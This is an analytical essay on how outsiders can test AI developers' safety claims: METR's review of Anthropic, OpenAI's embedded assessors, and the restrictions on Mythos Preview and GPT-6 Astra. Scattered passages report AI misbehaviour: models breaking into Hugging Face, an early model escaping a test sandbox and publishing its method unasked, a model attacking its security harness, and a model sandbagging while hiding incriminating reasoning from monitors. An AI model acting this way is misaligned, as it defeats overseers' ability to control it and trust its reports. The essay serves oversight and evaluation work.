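METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, got a much closer look at Anthropic. From mid-August to late October 2026, a small team examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

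Outsiders could not have investigated this by themselves, because much of the speed-up appears only in the scores of models that Anthropic has not released. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how much a tool has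 helped them.

METR's access was perhaps most valuable because it let the team compare the public and private versions of a risk report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed how close to two Anthropic thought the speedup was.

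METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Critics of Mythos Preview suspected Anthropic of exaggerating a model's power. In this case, the public version made the company's AI sound somewhat less powerful than the private version did. An evaluator who can read the private figures might catch either distortion.

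But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For example, METR found no major obstacle that would stop research from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, which thezvi complains about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

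Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up too. That is a reasonable argument for hiding what causes the acceleration.

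So readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR has much less to gain from a particular answer. But METR could still be misled. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, it wrote that its own practices at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review.

### What OpenAI promised, and what its assessors got

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised its evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

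| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI pre-approves the employees it may speak to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
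| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Not announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI said the assessors would get some of the same resources as its researchers, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is far more than outside evaluators have usually received, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

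Apollo Research also published its terms. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

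Apollo disclosed these limits, but the strongest complaints about the programme came from outsiders. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. This answers part of the complaint, but an employee still can't report a problem without OpenAI finding out.

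Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, wrote that during his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. According to thezvi, OpenAI had dismissed Balesni and two colleagues, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The three may therefore have a grievance, but the dismissals could also make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

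After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and another researcher investigated for six days on OpenAI's premises. The terms excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR can now examine a major training run directly, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had also wanted to study internal incidents, using Hugging Face as its example.

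The bigger gap for a restricted model is that none of the four assessments is designed to test whether GPT-6 Astra's restricted cyber features are as dangerous as OpenAI says. All four concern whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI can prevent or detect it. Even if the assessors got everything Altman promised, outsiders would know little more about the capabilities OpenAI cites for restricting those features.

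### What the law requires

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The code helps companies comply with duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Apollo Research notes that, under the code, adequate access for a company's own evaluators includes the model's written reasoning and, where appropriate, its internals. Apollo wants the Commission to issue guidelines that require similarly deep access for outside evaluators. The Act covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it may do little about a model that never leaves an American company.

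Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory under SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary, according to MINT Research. The audits cover compliance, so an auditor could find that a company had followed all its procedures without testing whether a withheld model can do what the company claims.

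### Would evaluators endanger the model?

A developer can object that giving more people access increases the risk that the model will leak or be misused. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk. An evaluator with a version that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. Someone who studies the safety filters could learn how to get past them, and the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies might also accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another.

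Besides on-site work, suggested precautions include accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything an evaluator opens. Other industries already use these precautions, though they take staff time.

The objection is also hard to reconcile with how Anthropic distributed Mythos Preview. Roughly 200 organisations have had access through Project Glasswing, so five more teams of evaluators would add little risk if they used the same interface. Access to the model's internals is more sensitive, so the company can reasonably require evaluators who need it to work under supervision at its offices.

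Keeping evaluations in-house doesn't remove the risk either, since OpenAI's own staff were running the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Who picks the evaluators?

A company that chooses its own evaluators may choose people who are unlikely to embarrass it. Consider the sceptic from the break-even example, who puts the probability of the developer's claim at 0.3 and would support the restriction only if it were above 0.6. Suppose a strict evaluator would confirm a true claim 95% of the time and a false one 20% of the time (invented figures). If this evaluator confirms the claim, its probability rises to

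0.3 × 0.95 ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.67

and the sceptic should now support the restriction. If a friendlier evaluator would confirm a false claim 70% of the time, the same verdict raises the probability only to 0.37. A developer that is telling the truth should therefore prefer a strict evaluator, because only a strict one can win over its critics.

METR's record suggests that evaluators can disagree with a company and keep their access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too vaguely worded. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR more data than before. METR accepts no payment for these assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though companies give it access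 and free use of their models. It still depends on their goodwill, since it could not do this work if they all denied it access.

Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, so the arrangement looks to thezvi a lot like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but most people would hesitate to call a possible acquisition target an outside auditor.

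OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is sensible, but the same power could exclude a known critic. Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors can examine. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.)

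Brundage has suggested funding audits from a common industry pool, or letting companies pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. AVERI refuses money from the leading AI companies but accepts free credits for using their models. Having someone else choose the auditor would most directly prevent companies from picking friendly evaluators, but AISI's experience shows that an independently chosen evaluator also needs a right to see the model.

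### Who decides what the public reads?

Evaluators with deep access and complete independence may still be unable to share their findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with assessors at the time. Assessors needed written approval before publishing anything, and the contracts treated the outputs of any model not released to the general public as confidential. OpenAI could therefore generally block results about a model for as long as it kept the model locked, although one extract lifts the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it approved several reports.

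The 2026 terms are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with authority over the company will read them. The public will see results only for released models, which it can already test.

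*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This resembles coordinated disclosure, and it makes sense when an assessor has found a way past a safeguard that an attacker could use. But if an assessor finds that a model succeeds less often than its developer claimed, there is nothing to patch, so the developer has no security reason to delay publication.

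## How to tell a safety claim from capability marketing

Outside assessors may reach a restricted model months after its launch, or never. Until they do, most people have to judge the restriction from the developer's own announcement, which can work as a warning and as an advertisement. It helps to ask what each statement commits the developer to. A developer that makes a full safety claim gives its critics six things to hold it to:

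1. the threat, meaning who could do what harm with the model
2. a threshold, set before testing, for how capable is too capable
3. the measurement that crossed the threshold
4. the marginal risk
5. the safeguard that is supposed to reduce the danger
6. the condition for lifting the restriction

A company marketing a model only has to claim that it is better than others, and can omit all six. The company can truthfully call almost every new flagship its most capable model yet, whether or not the model is dangerous.

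The test applies to individual statements rather than to whole companies, because one announcement often contains both safety claims and capability marketing. In Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing*, Anthropic's Logan Graham said Mythos had a limited release because its capabilities called for a very different approach to security. He also said it wrote the best poetry of any model he had used.

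A statement about safety can also be a claim of superiority, and quoting it without the related risks can turn it into advertising. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far, meaning the one that most reliably behaves as its developers intend. But it also said the model probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released, because people give a more capable model harder tasks and watch it less closely.

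### Two announcements, item by item

Anthropic explained the restriction of Mythos Preview in its April announcement, the technical post by Carlini and colleagues, and the system card. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the company's reasons for restricting GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber features. OpenAI published it on 1 September, two days before the model launched.

| Item | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
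|---|---|---|
| Threat | Present: attackers could find and exploit flaws faster | Present: malicious users, or the model acting without authorisation |
| Threshold set beforehand | Absent: the decision "does not stem from" the company's scaling policy | Present: a written definition of "Critical" |
| Measurement | Present: many more working exploits than earlier models | Partial: new attacks on one browser and one operating system, where the definition requires "many" systems |
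| Marginal risk | Partial: scores only for Anthropic's own models | Partial: scores only for OpenAI's own models |
| Safeguard | Present: vetted partners and automatic monitoring | Present: refusals, filters, monitoring and limited access |
| Condition for lifting | Partial: better safeguards, with no test or date | Partial: wider access for defenders later, with no test or date |

### Mythos Preview

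Anthropic named the threat clearly but did not estimate how much damage it might do. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate report published the same day, examines whether the model might cause harm on its own initiative. The report excludes "intentional misuse", which was why Anthropic restricted the model.

The missing threshold is the most serious gap, because a developer can publish any of the other five items later but has to set a threshold before the tests. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* includes two readings of the footnote about the scaling policy. One is that the policy had failed to stop a model dangerous enough to withhold. The other is that Anthropic was worried about a specific threat, not about a general intelligence too powerful to release. The second reading fits the card better, since the card's discussion of the policy covers chemical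 and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks. On either reading, Anthropic did not name a threshold that the model's cyber skills had crossed.

The measurements are much stronger. Carlini and colleagues reported 181 Firefox exploits without saying how many attempts the model made, but the system card describes what appears to be the same test. Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each of 50 groups of known crashes, or 250 attempts in total. If this is the same test, the model succeeded about 72% of the time.

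According to the card, almost all the successful attempts relied on the same two flaws, so the result shows that the model could reliably pick out the most useful flaws, not that it could exploit 181 different ones. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Altogether, it used four distinct flaws to take control of the program, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Readers learn more about the model from the number of distinct flaws than from the more exciting count of 181 exploits.

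Outsiders can't always check a measurement that is marked as present. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not independently reproduce several of the card's strongest results, partly because these depended on Anthropic's internal test software or very large computing budgets. Simula noted that this is common across the industry.

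Anthropic gave no competitors' scores on cyber tests, but it did address marginal risk in its advice to defenders. Carlini and colleagues advised those without access to start using public models, including other companies', because these were already "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities", though much worse at building exploits. This narrows the claimed danger to building exploits. Anthropic was also, in effect, telling potential customers that a competitor's product could do much of the work, which would be unusual in an advertisement.

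Besides limiting access, Anthropic monitored its partners' use for three kinds of request: clearly prohibited work such as writing computer worms, riskier work with some legitimate uses such as developing exploits, and common security work such as looking for flaws. It did not block any of these requests, so that defenders could work freely. For general releases, it planned to block the first kind and most of the second.

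Wider release depended on such safeguards, which Anthropic planned to try first on a less dangerous Opus model. Willison, a software developer with no access to Mythos Preview, found the risks credible and called the delay "a reasonable trade-off". But Anthropic never said what the safeguards had to achieve. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company was selling a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Without a stated test, outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved that quickly or Anthropic had become willing to accept more risk.

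In September, Anthropic loosened the restriction a little further by letting all users use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws. Again, it had not said in advance what would justify the change.

### The "Critical" designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, classifies a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

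OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023. It repeated the definition on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It was still testing the model then, so it had committed to the definition before it had the final results.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. All 20 were disclosed between June and August. On this version, Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. Astra also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system,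 and built a complete attack on each.

These results are impressive, but they cover two systems, a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI has not said how many count as "many". The post also omits how many systems the experts tried and how often Astra failed. Anthropic had strong measurements but no threshold to compare them with, while OpenAI had a threshold that its published measurements may not reach.

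OpenAI may have been right to label Astra Critical early, since a nearly Critical model needs strong protection too. But the label also makes the product sound impressive. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, describes Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed and, in the next sentence, as its first Critical one.

Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol shows OpenAI's progress, but it is of little use for judging how much risk Astra would add to that from models already available. *Path to Astra* does not compare Astra with GLM-5.3, which an attacker could download by September, or with Anthropic's Mythos models, which approved customers could use by then.

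OpenAI was more precise about its safeguards. When testers used tricks to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of success against Astra, an attacker who tried ten would get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time. The protection therefore depends heavily on the separate filters and account monitoring OpenAI put behind the refusals.

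OpenAI also tested for the second threat, a model that attacks something without permission. It gave models very hard exploit tasks, along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI said a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber features first, and more defenders would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Like Anthropic, it did not say what had to happen before it widened access.

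### Thresholds without numbers

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has reviewed many system cards, complains that Anthropic's decisions about thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes". He says the company gathers a lot of data, the scores go up, and then somebody decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

In his review of Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz describes a test in which expert teams used the model on difficult biology projects. None of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the company's mind.

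Mowshowitz asked the same about cybersecurity. Anthropic said Mythos 5.2 could not carry out cyber operations "completely and autonomously", although it had scored near the maximum on ExploitBench and solved 341 of 869 tasks on ExploitGym, both tests of building exploits. Mowshowitz admitted that he did not know where the line should be either.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic acknowledged that it relied increasingly on subjective judgement. Most of the tests that produce clear scores had become too easy for the model. The company had numerical thresholds for automated AI research, and the model passed all but one. For example, it sped up a training task 52-fold, where the threshold was fourfold. Anthropic still decided that the model could not yet replace its researchers, and said it had not used these scores to decide.

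These were "rule-out" thresholds, so a high score was not the alarm it may appear to be. A low score would have shown that the model was too weak to worry about, while a high score meant only that Anthropic had to look more closely. It then relied mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model, and gave examples of the model's failures. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial that still contained errors after the user had twice asked it to check the facts. Anthropic conceded that the basis for such a judgement is hard to show to outsiders. This is a fair explanation for the research threshold, but the card contains no similar explanation for the decision to withhold the model over its cyber skills.

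People can still dispute a safety claim that comes with a number. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes doubling the rate of progress. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate for Mythos 5.2 was a factor of 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28), and 32 of 100 recalculations came out at 2 or more. Anthropic said the model was below the threshold, and Mowshowitz replied that the company could not be confident of this. The day after the model's release, Anthropic said in a financial filing that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models.

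The number was still useful because Mowshowitz could point to the calculation he thought was wrong. Nobody can check "many hardened systems" that way. OpenAI could, for instance, have listed 15 systems in advance and called a model Critical if it broke into at least ten.

### What the restriction shows by itself

A restriction is also evidence, because a developer is more likely to withhold a model that is dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much more seriously an outsider should take the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. The developer would restrict a dangerous model 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. After the developer restricts the model, the probability that it is dangerous is

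0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose that the developer is short of computing capacity, as the Financial Times reported of Anthropic, and would therefore restrict a harmless model 60% of the time. The probability becomes

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The developer is just as careful with dangerous models in both cases. An observer learns less from the restriction in the second case only because the developer has another reason for it. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely the developer is to restrict a dangerous model than a harmless one. This likelihood ratio is 9 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

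The ratio could also fall if restricted launches become routine. In April, Axios asked whether Anthropic's limited release would become a template. If companies restricted half of their harmless models because customers expected advanced products to be restricted, the probability in the example would be 64%.

These figures also hold only if the developer can usually recognise danger. A restriction is direct evidence only of what the developer believes, or wants others to believe. OpenAI, for example, seems to have been sincerely worried about GPT-2 but could still have been wrong about the danger.

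### Evidence that would help

Further evidence is useful if a developer with a harmless model would be much less likely to produce it than one with a dangerous model. Superlatives are weak evidence because a company would call its new model the best ever whether or not it was dangerous.

Giving up revenue is better evidence. Suppose that 60% of developers with a dangerous model would turn away a lot of business to keep it restricted, but only 20% of those with a harmless one would. That ratio of 3 would raise the observer's estimate that the model is dangerous from 60% to 82%. But the company has to actually lose something. The free credits for Project Glasswing are weak evidence because free trials also attract customers. A company also gives up nothing by declining sales it has no capacity to serve. Anthropic's decision to keep blocking high-risk requests after Fable 5 went on sale is more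 convincing, because some customers would presumably have paid for the blocked features.

OpenAI also accepted some drawbacks to its safeguards. It monitors Astra's use of tools for unauthorised behaviour, which takes a lot of computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A company that only wanted an impressive label would be reluctant to annoy its customers this way. OpenAI's two-week pause in some training is weaker evidence about Astra, because the company paused after its models broke into Hugging Face and might have paused regardless of Astra.

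Publishing unfavourable results can also help, but a frightening result can advertise a model's power even as it raises doubts about its safety. Anthropic reported that an early version of Mythos Preview, told to escape from a test computer, succeeded and then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Axios listed the incident among the "wildest" things the model had done and compared the model's system card to a thriller.

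Anthropic's duller admissions are more informative because they would not help to sell the model. The company disclosed that the model had failed to find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, which makes the model look weaker. It also admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them, which makes the company look careless.

OpenAI published a result that weakens its own safety case. The company relies partly on reading Astra's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but it found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI had an obvious reason to leave this out, so publishing it makes the company's other safety statements somewhat more credible.

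If developers with a dangerous model were twice as likely to publish unfavourable results as those with a harmless one, the observer's estimate would rise from 82% to 90%. The lost revenue and the unfavourable results together would then have made up for the doubt about computing capacity. This calculation treats the two signs as independent, but they may not be. A company with a strong reputation for caution might give up revenue and publish unfavourable results to protect that reputation, whatever its model was like.

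Anthropic and OpenAI both invited outside testers, but how much this supports a safety claim depends on the terms. An invitation is stronger evidence if testers can publish what they find, because they could then expose a developer that exaggerated what its model can do.

### Two readings of Mythos Preview

Some of Anthropic's critics had distrusted its warnings long before April. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a regulatory strategy "based on fear-mongering". Clark had earlier worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that Anthropic's talk of safety was not merely a commercial tactic.

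Parts of the April launch are consistent with marketing. Carlini and colleagues called it "a watershed moment for security", which is not a testable claim. Anthropic also published cyber scores only for its own models, although the system card did report that no other leading model had completed one of the outside testers' simulated attacks. The examples the company described at length were showcase findings.

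Mowshowitz took the opposite view in *Claude Mythos the system card*. He expected chaos if Anthropic sold the model to anyone with a credit card, because attackers would get exploits for "essentially all the software on Earth". He also noted that Anthropic could in theory have used those exploits itself, and credited it with refusing that power. His prediction goes further than the published tests support, since the model failed against the up-to-date sandbox. But the exploit results and the company's continued refusal to sell those abilities to the general public support his main point well, which is that Anthropic was responding to a specific threat.

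Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, said that the warning about Mythos Preview had alarmed Washington but held some truth. This carries more weight than the same remark from an ally of the company, because he had good reason to call the warning empty if he thought it was.

The two readings are compatible, since Anthropic could be worried about a real danger and still describe it in the way that made its product look best. The marketing reading is a good reason to discount the superlatives and hand-picked examples, but a much weaker reason to doubt the exploit tests. Those results became less impressive but more believable once Anthropic disclosed that they depended on four flaws.
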